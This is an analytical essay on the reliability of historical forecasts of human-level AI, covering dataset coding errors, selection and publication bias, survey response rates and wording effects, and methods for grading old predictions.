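In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) pointed out that the public spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. Eight of its columns recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, for example by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The last label seems to cover both experts who gave an opinion without justifying it and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper, and the other 33 match the number of "non-experts". Sotala thought the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding came from an error.

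Because of the mistake, Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both worked on AI, counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, a Life journalist, counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions and not on others.

Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty were dubious for other reasons. Putting people in the wrong group makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 45% of real experts and 25% of everyone else predict AI in 16 to 25 years. If a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other, the measured shares become 41% and 29%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.

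The sample was also too small to show that experts and non-experts agree. Even with correct labels, the difference between 21 out of 62 and 13 out of 33 would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Agreement would also be only weak evidence against expertise. AI Impacts notes that laypeople may get their dates from experts, so both groups could be equally well informed.

Armstrong and Sotala accidentally found that people who gave reasons predicted about the same dates as people who gave none. Grace doesn't find this surprising, since Kurzweil, for example, would predict about the same date whether or not he mentioned hardware trends.

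AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters by occupation or by what they were known for. It separated researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at human-level AI, from other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong used these groups for a recount, which Grace published with her correction. The table adds the median dates that AI Impacts calculated for statements made since 2000.

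| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, statements since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but still saw a clear tendency in every group except "others" to predict that AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years. The evidence for this is thin among AI researchers outside AGI. His percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those sizes are right, these researchers made 22 predictions, of which six fell in that range and five were for more than 75 years ahead.

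The median date predicted by AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers. Self-selection, rather than knowledge, may explain the whole gap, because someone who expects human-level AI within a few decades has more reason to make a career of building it. AI Impacts estimates that choosing forecasters from an optimistic population moves the median date about two decades earlier. The recount therefore shows that the type of forecaster may matter, but it doesn't show which type is more accurate.

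### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts (2015) had published an edited version of the collection before Grace's correction. It removed surveys, repeated predictions, statements that did not seem to be about general AI, and some statements that appeared to have been collected in a biased way. It also added a few missing predictions. These changes reduced the collection from 95 entries to 65. The spreadsheet keeps the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most with an explanation.

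Removing almost a third of the entries barely changed the averages. Under Armstrong's coding rule, the mean date moved from 2040 to 2046 and the median stayed at 2030. Duplicates therefore don't explain the median, but a median can stay the same while the spread of predictions around it changes. In the original data, 36% of predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead. In Armstrong's recount, which used the edited version, the same share fell 10 to 25 years ahead, a range six years wider. The bunching seems to have weakened, though Armstrong also switched to AI Impacts' way of reading dates for the recount, which may explain part of the change.

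AI Impacts did not check whether the paper's findings held up in the edited data, partly because the findings were mostly qualitative and people can disagree about whether two graphs show "a visible difference". It did compare statements from before and after 2000. If forecasters always named the same number of years, the two sets of horizons should look alike, and they did. The share of people predicting AI by a given horizon never differed by more than about 15 percentage points between the two sets.

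This was a weak test because it compared only about 18 early and 41 late statements. With samples that small, the standard test would count a gap as statistically significant only if it reached almost 40 points. AI Impacts also acknowledges that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The comparison therefore covers a much shorter period than "before and after 2000" suggests.

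The six oldest statements, all from before 1980, do look different, since every one had a horizon below the overall median of 30 years. If each independently had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. But the early AI scientists were a small circle and probably influenced one another, so six short horizons are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. A 1972 survey also gave a later median date than these public statements.

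### Three groups of forecasters

Muehlhauser, who had helped commission the collection, examined the edited version in 2016 and found that most of it came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five of the forecasts, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. They discussed future technology on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or kept in touch with people who did. A further 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

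Together these make up 46 of the 65 entries, or 71%, which agrees with Muehlhauser's summary of "about 70%". But he puts the number of other forecasts at 29. The correct number is probably 19, because 29 would bring the total to 75 and reduce the three groups' share to 61%. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, the same study under Open Philanthropy's new name, also gives "about 70%".

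Kruel's interviews matter most for what the collection can show about recent researchers. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 27 of his interviewees in the dataset, four more than Muehlhauser does, perhaps because versions of the dataset differ. Ten of the 27 were AGI researchers and 13 were other AI researchers. The edited collection has only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers who made predictions since 2000, so by these counts about four fifths of the recent researchers come from his interviews.

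Kruel asked his interviewees by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty gave full answers, with median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070. The median 50% date was 23 or 24 years ahead, inside the range that later became famous. These interviews may have produced a good part of the peak, but because they record only what people thought in 2011 and 2012, they can't show that forecasters in every decade put AI the same number of years ahead.

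The collection has hardly any forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s, so it cannot support a claim about every decade. Muehlhauser counted three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to when it would match the brain. Twenty almost empty years therefore separate the forecasts of a few founders of the field from those of futurists in the 1990s and researchers in the early 2010s.

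People in the same group also influence one another, so each additional forecast adds less information. If forecasts within each of the three groups had a correlation of 0.2 and the remaining 19 were independent, the 65 entries would carry about as much information as 30 independent ones.

Some entries may be wrong. Muehlhauser notes that the compilers often worked without the original sources, and that he frequently found later accounts in this subject that differed from the originals. He also found several suitable forecasts missing from the collection, and suspects that more reading would turn up many others.

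### Comparing failed predictions with all predictions

Armstrong and Sotala saw an "uncanny similarity" between the horizons of the 15 failed predictions and those of the others, and took it as a sign that forecasters were still making the same mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference is a fallacy, because predictions with short horizons have more time to fail.

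An invented example shows why. In 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict when AI will arrive. Each time, one says ten years, one says twenty and one says thirty. The table shows what has happened to their predictions by the end of 2010, if AI has not arrived.

| Made in | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
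| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, open | 2030, open |
| 2010 | 2020, open | 2030, open | 2040, open |

Three ten-year predictions have failed, along with two twenty-year predictions and one thirty-year prediction. Their average horizon is (3 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 30) / 6, or 16.7 years, while the average for all twelve is 20. The failures have a shorter average because fewer of the longer predictions have reached their dates. Every generation made the same predictions, so the difference doesn't mean that the people who failed were unusually optimistic.

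More generally, if people make predictions at a steady rate for T years, the share of those with a horizon of h years that has come due by the end is 1 − h/T (for h less than T). After sixty years, five sixths of the ten-year predictions are due, a third of the forty-year ones, and none of the sixty-year ones. The bias is small if horizons are short compared with the period covered. In the example, it would disappear if the groups had spoken a century apart. In the real dataset, AI Impacts puts both the typical horizon and the typical gap between predictions at around twenty years, so the bias could be large.

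If forecasters' horizons stay the same over time, the failed predictions should have shorter horizons on average than the full set. If the two sets look the same, the horizons must have changed. In the example, half of the failed predictions are for ten years, a third for twenty and a sixth for thirty. For the full set to have these proportions, at least nine people would have to replace the three in 2010, with six saying ten years and three saying twenty. Their average horizon would be 13.3 years, compared with 20 for the earlier groups. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala noticed would therefore suggest that newer forecasters had become more optimistic, which is the opposite of what they inferred.

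Fifteen failures are too few to support a strong conclusion here either. Those 15 predictions are also part of the full set, and this overlap alone makes the graphs look more alike. A fair comparison uses all the predictions from each of two periods, whether or not they have failed, as AI Impacts did with the statements from before and after 2000.

### When a constant horizon is reasonable

A forecaster who said in 1970 that AI was twenty years away could reasonably say the same in 1990 if the chance of AI arriving stayed about the same from year to year. People often laugh at the idea that AI is always twenty years away because a forecaster who repeats that answer seems to have learned nothing.

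Suppose that in any year when AI does not yet exist, the chance that it arrives is 3.5%. The chance that it has still not arrived after n years is 0.965ⁿ. After twenty years this is 0.49, so the forecaster should give AI a 51% chance of arriving within twenty years. If those years pass without AI, the chance for the following year is still 3.5%, just as the chance of rolling a six is the same after ten failed rolls. The forecaster should therefore again say that AI will probably take about twenty years.

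Someone who reasoned like this from 1950 on would have named 1970, then 1990, then 2010, and a grader would count three misses out of three. But at a 3.5% chance per year, the forecaster gave sixty years without AI a probability of 0.965⁶⁰, or about 12%. A sceptic who put the yearly chance at 0.5% would have given the same sixty years a probability of 74%. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by about six to one, which is weaker evidence than three misses out of three might suggest.

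The yearly chance of achieving AI should stay the same only if the reasons for raising and lowering it roughly balance. Each year without AI is a small sign that the problem is hard. A forecaster in 1970 might think AI is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% chance each year, or hard, with a 1% chance, which gives an overall chance of 5.5% for the first year. After twenty years without success, the forecaster should think AI is probably hard, and the yearly chance should fall to about 2.2%. That alone would lengthen the predicted horizon, while faster computers and better methods should shorten it. If the horizon stays at twenty years, it may be because two large corrections cancelled out or because forecasters did not reconsider it.

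AI Impacts treats unchanging horizons as some evidence that forecasters ignore what happens around them, but weaker evidence than it may seem. A better test is whether forecasters changed their dates after events that should have changed them. This test requires repeated forecasts from the same people, and the edited collection has few because AI Impacts removed predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart.

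A constant yearly chance also doesn't explain why so many people chose similar horizons. Horizons of 16 to 25 years correspond to yearly chances of about 2.7% to 4.2%, and it would be strange if a third of all forecasters had independently calculated a number in that range. Some may have liked the sound of "twenty years", or wanted a date soon enough to be interesting but late enough to be safe. AI Impacts sees weak evidence for a cluster around twenty years and little evidence that a bias caused it.

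### How people cite the finding in 2026

The claim that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked is still repeated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the direction of human researchers, lists this tendency among the weaknesses of expert surveys and calls it "moving horizon" bias. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn that the claim comes from a limited dataset.

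Besides being small, the dataset consists mostly of individual statements, which are poor evidence about surveys. Two of the decades it covers have almost no entries, so it cannot show what people would have answered "regardless of when asked".

An older and stronger version of the claim also recirculated in 2025, when *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey paper by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom from a 2016 book, was reposted. The paper says that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks, and cites the follow-up paper by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh. That wording omits that most of the predictions in the collection were outside the range.

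Recent forecasts don't fit a fixed horizon either. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the horizon shrank from about fifty years to about seven. If the forecasters had kept saying "twenty years", their date would have moved from 2040 to 2046. Metaculus's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others, but that alone would not explain why the date moved nearly four decades earlier.

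### Which entries have come due

The number of entries that have come due is rising quickly. The median date in the original collection is 2030, so about 48 of the 95 entries name 2030 or earlier. Fifteen had failed by 2012, which leaves roughly 33 to come due between then and the end of 2030. In the edited version, the median date for statements made before 2000 is 2024, so about half of those have come due. The median for the early AI researchers alone is 1988.

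The dates that have passed include Turing's 2000 and all those I. J. Good gave for an ultraintelligent machine. Armstrong and Sotala cite J. Storrs Hall as predicting in 2011 that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which had not happened by 2021. Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Armstrong's own date of 2207 are still open.

Any prediction of human-level AI that came due before such AI existed had to be wrong. A prediction of AI by 2010 failed in 2010, while a prediction of AI by 2050 could not yet be scored. Zero out of 15 was therefore the only possible score in 2012, however skilled the forecasters were. Only predictions that AI would not arrive by some date could have been right by then, and Armstrong's method did not assign a year to those.

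Entries for 2025 and 2026 are harder to grade than older ones because the verdict depends more on what each forecaster meant by human-level AI. Kruel's question asked only about science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and allowed the AI to be better than humans "perhaps unevenly". Current systems come much closer to that description than to Darrach's machine, which could grease a car and play office politics. Kruel's median interviewee gave a 10% chance that the AI in his question would exist by 2025, so a grader who decides that it had not arrived by then should not count that answer as a miss.

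## Opinions that were never published, and what surveys recover

Most people who have had an opinion about when human-level AI would arrive never put it on record. The Armstrong–Sotala dataset contains only 95 timelines from six decades of research. This sample is small, and it may also be biased, because there are reasons to think that people who expected AI soon were more likely to say so. Surveys are the main way to check for this bias, since they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date.

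### Why early dates reach print

People tend to say what they think others don't already believe. AI Impacts notes that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", although this probably doesn't reflect what most people think. Likewise, someone writing a book about the future wants to surprise readers, which favours very early or very late dates over the ones everybody expects. For much of the history of AI, the surprising claim was that machines would soon match people, but if early dates become the common opinion, the same tendency will favour late ones.

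Perhaps few researchers think their views are unusual enough to publish. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 671 researchers how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive. Only 10% answered "a lot". If only they published dates, the public record would represent a tenth of the field.

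Other reasons, such as the greater interest in near events, favour only early dates. Leaving out later dates can have a large effect. Suppose ten people write books about 2050, and they expect human-level AI in 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095. Their median date is 2050, but only the five who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, and the median of those five is 2025. A reader who collects the published predictions gets a median 25 years too early, even though all ten writers are honest. Similarly, when people discuss the next twenty years, only those who expect AI by then have a reason to mention it.

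### Optimists join the field

Even if every AI researcher published a predicted date for human-level AI, the dates would probably be earlier than those of equally well-informed outsiders, because the field attracts optimists. Suppose half of all well-informed students expect human-level AI within fifty years, and they are three times as likely as the other half to go into AI research. Three quarters of the field will then expect it within fifty years, even if researchers know nothing that outsiders don't, and a survey that every researcher answered would give the same figure.

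AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the 18-year gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as roughly the largest this bias could be. Some of the gap might arise because the loss of optimists has left the other researchers too pessimistic as a group. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because that group is so much larger that losing a few optimists hardly changes it.

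The evidence consists of statements by 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers. For almost any date this century, the share who predict AI by then is at least 20 percentage points higher among the AGI researchers, but in groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 35 points. AI Impacts also didn't check whether the AGI researchers had made their statements earlier. If they had, they could have named earlier dates even while expecting AI to take the same number of years as everyone else did.

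Optimists distort a collection of predictions only if they are overrepresented in it, and in this one they probably are. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes the people who pursue general AI directly as a small minority of AI researchers. But they made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000 in the edited dataset, and about two fifths of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them.

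### Statements compared with surveys

AI Impacts expects publication bias to be much weaker in surveys. People who receive a questionnaire don't need a special reason to state a view, and answering takes far less time than writing a book. Respondents are usually anonymous, so they can't use their answers to win attention. They also tend to decide whether to take part before they see the questions.

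AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing seven groups of survey respondents with people of similar backgrounds who had made public statements. The dates below are medians, with a range where a group's respondents came from more than one background.

| Survey | Respondents | Similar public statements | Survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
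| Kruel's interviews | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| AI@50 conference | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts describes the difference as "on the order of a decade" on the page with this table and as "less than a decade" on another page. The table can support either description, because the four differences given in years average just under ten, or just over five without the Bainbridge survey.

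Neither estimate deserves much confidence. AI Impacts acknowledges that Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison. They supplied about four fifths of the recent researchers in the dataset, so the two Kruel rows mostly compare people with themselves. The Bainbridge row depends on a date of 2062 for public statements by "others", but the same page also gives 2101 as their median for statements since 2000. Using 2101 would make the survey's date 16 years earlier than the date from public statements, instead of 23 years later. AI Impacts doesn't explain the discrepancy, and only six people in this group had made statements since 2000.

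The AI@50 row probably understates the difference. At this 2006 conference, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, participants voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 23 chose a date within fifty years, 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 50 chose "never". The median answer was therefore later than 2056, by an unknown amount. The 2056 in the table seems to be just the end of the fifty-year range.

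The vote also shows how easily such opinions disappear. A magazine published a report on the conference but not the results of the vote. Müller and Bostrom later obtained them from the organisers and published a selection. Someone who read only the public statements of the time would not have known that four out of five people in the room expected to wait more than fifty years or forever.

The remaining row, AGI-09, compares 21 survey respondents with 13 people who made statements. About ten of those 13 were Kruel's interviewees, so most of the "public statements" in this row are answers to an interviewer's written questions. This comparison therefore can't measure the real gap between volunteered dates and requested ones, which could be well over a decade.

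### The 1972 poll

The oldest known survey about human-level AI is much better evidence of what the public record leaves out. Donald Michie, who directed AI research at Edinburgh, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). The survey was a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development, so one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

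Michie apparently ran the poll himself, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says this is unclear. Powell (2023) reports in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that he found the questionnaire in the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation. Michie had given two copies to each participant at a small conference on Lake Como in June 1972, one for the first day and one for the last. He later gave the same questionnaire to the 67 computer scientists. It asked when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty years.

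The answers Michie plotted were 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Coefficient Giving gives the results from a clearer table that other researchers published in 1973:

| Human-level AI expected | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Müller and Bostrom read the five points on Michie's graph as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%, which add up to only 62%. These are probably numbers of people. If so, they correspond to 29%, 31% and 40%, close to the shares in the table.

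The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, but respondents could not choose any number between 20 and 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that people who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50. If the middle group's true expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. The questionnaire apparently had no question about how confident respondents were.

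Michie also asked about the consequences, and most respondents thought success would enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered chose "negligible", most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". These worries hardly appear in the best-known quotations of the period, apart from Good's and the ones in Darrach's article.

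The six public statements from before 1980 in the edited dataset all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, so a grader who had only those would conclude that everyone was too optimistic. The poll adds 63 respondents, about 26 of whom correctly expected to wait more than fifty years. Counted by person, the record changes from none right out of six to about 26 out of 69. Armstrong's method concealed this by entering each survey as a single prediction. Grace found that the original dataset seemed to list the poll twice, once under Michie's name and once under the names of the researchers who reprinted it, but even two entries gave the whole poll only as much weight as two quotations.

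AI Impacts also compared the poll with ten surveys from 2005 onward. The poll's median of fifty years was the third longest of the eleven, while medians in the newer surveys were commonly twenty to forty years. Researchers in 1972 were therefore not obviously more optimistic than their successors, and the poll contradicts the idea that experts have said "twenty years" ever since Dartmouth.

Michie's survey can't show what researchers thought in 1957, when Simon made his chess prediction. Grace infers that the field moved quickly from early optimism to something like modern views, but most researchers may have held those views from the start. Michie also didn't explain how he chose the 67 people or whether others had refused. Powell describes how Michie filled the Lake Como conference largely with friends and colleagues from well-connected laboratories, and Michie may have found his respondents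 in a similar way. He was also defending his research against an official review that threatened its funding, which may have influenced some respondents' answers.

Muehlhauser found no comparable survey from the 33 years before 2005. The private opinions of AI researchers in that period, including the boom of the 1980s and the slump that followed, are therefore mostly lost.

### Who was invited and who answered

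A survey's denominator is everyone it invited. Müller and Bostrom report theirs in detail for the survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, which asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
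| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People from the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who answered. They also gave the earliest dates, and the overall median is the same as theirs. The survey is quoted as showing that experts expected human-level AI by 2040, but that date largely reflects the views of participants in two conferences that Bostrom and Müller helped to organise or host.

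Müller and Bostrom's invitation gave their names and said that Bostrom would use the results in his book *Superintelligence*, which could attract people interested in the subject and put off people who thought it foolish. Hubert Dreyfus replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email. Three answered, including two from the most-cited group, who gave earlier dates than was typical for that group. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no sign that non-respondents expected AI later, but the 25 who still did not answer may have shared Dreyfus's view.

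Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used a better sampling frame. In 2016 they invited all 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention the subject, the survey took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid. These choices made people's views on AI timelines less likely to affect whether they took part, but only 352 (21%) responded.

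Grace, Salvatier and colleagues then looked up public information about the respondents and about 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. Citations and seniority did not predict respondents' timelines, so it matters little whether respondents were typical in those respects. The similarity in country of origin matters more, because timelines varied by region. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America, so a survey that reached too few people from one region could easily have been wrong by a decade.

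The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* shows that people can also drop out after starting. Of the 2,652 authors invited, 524 responded (20%), but the forecasts used only 296 of the responses (11% of those invited). Most of the others, 214 people, had not answered the forecasting questions. Some may not have had the chance, because a technical error left questions out of part of the survey. Others may have deliberately skipped the questions after seeing what they were about, and hiding the subject in the invitation could not prevent this kind of selection.

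The same researchers also went back to the 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Over three years, this group's date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Comparing the same people should reveal real changes of mind, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. It was also only 3% of the authors invited in 2016. People educated in Asia made up 14% of those who responded again and 29% of those who did not, so the group probably already leaned towards later dates in 2016.

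Newer surveys often take more effort to answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 to question the same experts repeatedly. Its members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The explanations should make the forecasts more considered and easier to grade. But one reason to trust surveys over public statements was that they take little effort to answer, and people willing to spend 44 minutes on each of several surveys probably care more about the future of AI than the average researcher does.

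### How wording moves the median

Getting everyone to answer would not settle what they believe, because the same people can give very different dates depending on the question. The surveys by Grace and colleagues demonstrate this by giving randomly chosen respondents different versions. Some had to say when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others had to say when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Here are the years with an even chance, according to the combined forecasts:

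| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years ahead | 122 years ahead |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do every occupation about seventy years later than every task, and the gap was even larger in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through real examples may have made people more cautious. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science.

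A smaller change of wording also changes the answers. Half the respondents named a year for each of three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave a probability for each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone with consistent beliefs would give compatible answers either way. In 2023, those who named years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years ahead, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years ahead. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

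These differences are larger than the decade or so of publication bias that AI Impacts hoped to measure, so a gap between a survey and public statements can easily reflect how the question was asked. Comparing surveys with the same wording is safer. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined 37 years of 2022, so wording doesn't explain the change.

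A survey's headline date also depends on how it was calculated. Grace and colleagues got the 2047 date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. It is often called a median, as in the review by Sarma and colleagues, but it isn't the median of individual respondents' dates. Müller and Bostrom took the median of individual dates, but left out people who answered "never". Seven people gave that answer for an even chance, and 28 out of 170 did when asked for the year by which they were 90% sure. Counting those 28 as later than any date would make the published 90% median, 2075, later.

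Survey respondents may also give definitions less attention than the designers hope. The 2016 survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2019 survey asked new respondents about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2019 standard is easier to meet, but its combined date was 2060, two years later than the date calculated the same way from the 2016 answers.

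Readers can also mistake the question after the survey is over. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of the panel's members would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a reader complained, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two numbers can differ greatly, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

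### What non-response leaves open

Suppose that 15% of the people invited to a survey reply, and that 40% of them expect human-level AI within 20 years. The people who are known to expect it make up 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of everyone invited. Nothing is known about the other 85%. If none of them expect AI within 20 years, the share among everyone invited is 6%, and if all of them do, it is 91%. With r for the response rate and s for the share among those who reply,

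rs ≤ share among everyone invited ≤ rs + (1 − r)

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of invited people who did not reply. More replies narrow it only if a larger fraction of those invited reply. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so the usual margin of error around 40% is about two percentage points, but that margin assumes the respondents are a random selection. Nobody can calculate the range for Michie's poll, because the number of people he approached is unknown.

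The ends of the range are very unlikely. For the true share to be 6%, everyone who expected AI within 20 years must have replied, but fewer than one in ten of the others. The formula for selective memory gives more realistic limits if a and b are now the response rates of the two sides. A 40% share among the replies means odds of 2 to 3. The true odds would be 1 to 3, or 25%, if people who expect AI soon were twice as likely to reply as the others, and 4 to 3, or 57%, if they were half as likely.

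A successful follow-up with non-respondents would replace some of this guesswork with evidence. Suppose researchers choose 100 non-respondents at random and persuade 60 to answer, perhaps by telephoning or offering more money, and 18 of the 60 expect AI within 20 years. Then between 18% and 58% of the 100 expect it, depending on the views of the 40 who still refuse.

| What is known or assumed about non-respondents | Possible share among everyone invited |
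|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% to 91% |
| Neither side was more than three times as likely to reply | 18% to 67% |
| Neither side was more than twice as likely to reply | 25% to 57% |
| 60 of 100 chosen at random answer a follow-up, and 18 expect AI within 20 years | 21% to 55%, plus sampling error |

The follow-up gives about the same range as the assumption in the third row, without assuming anything about who replies. Müller and Bostrom took the right approach, but their follow-up got only three answers from 28 people, which could hardly narrow the range. Getting sixty answers would take far less work than inviting thousands more researchers, and would reveal more about what people who didn't reply to the survey think.

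## How old predictions are marked right or wrong

Ray Kurzweil judged that 94% of one set of his predictions came true, and 86% of another. Other graders gave him between 7% and 42%. They did not all grade the same predictions, but much of the spread comes from how strictly they read them. Someone who has collected predictions fairly can still get almost any score by choosing the grading rules afterwards.

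### The procedure

To prevent this, a grader can work in a fixed order:

1. List every prediction in the set, including the vague ones.
2. Pick out those that are due, and count separately any that events settled before the named date.
3. Write down what would make each one right, before looking up what happened.
4. Remove the author's name.
5. Give the list, in random order, to at least two people who grade it separately.
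6. Report how far they agreed before they discussed their differences.
7. Publish every entry with its grades, including the ambiguous and ungradable ones.

Predictions settled before their deadline should be counted separately, because often only one outcome can be settled early. Suppose someone predicted in 2021 that Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A grader could mark this wrong in 2025, but could not have marked it right until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* to warn people who test AI forecasters on past questions. They recommend keeping only questions that could have been resolved either way by the time of grading.

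### Writing the test first

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found few, partly because many of them gave no clear way to tell whether they had come true. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

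Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers working for Muehlhauser found two sources for the true number, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Even with good data, a grader has to decide how close a forecast must be to count as right. Muehlhauser lists a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% too high. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast overestimated the rise by about a quarter. A grader who chose the margin of error after seeing these numbers could justify marking the forecast either right or wrong.

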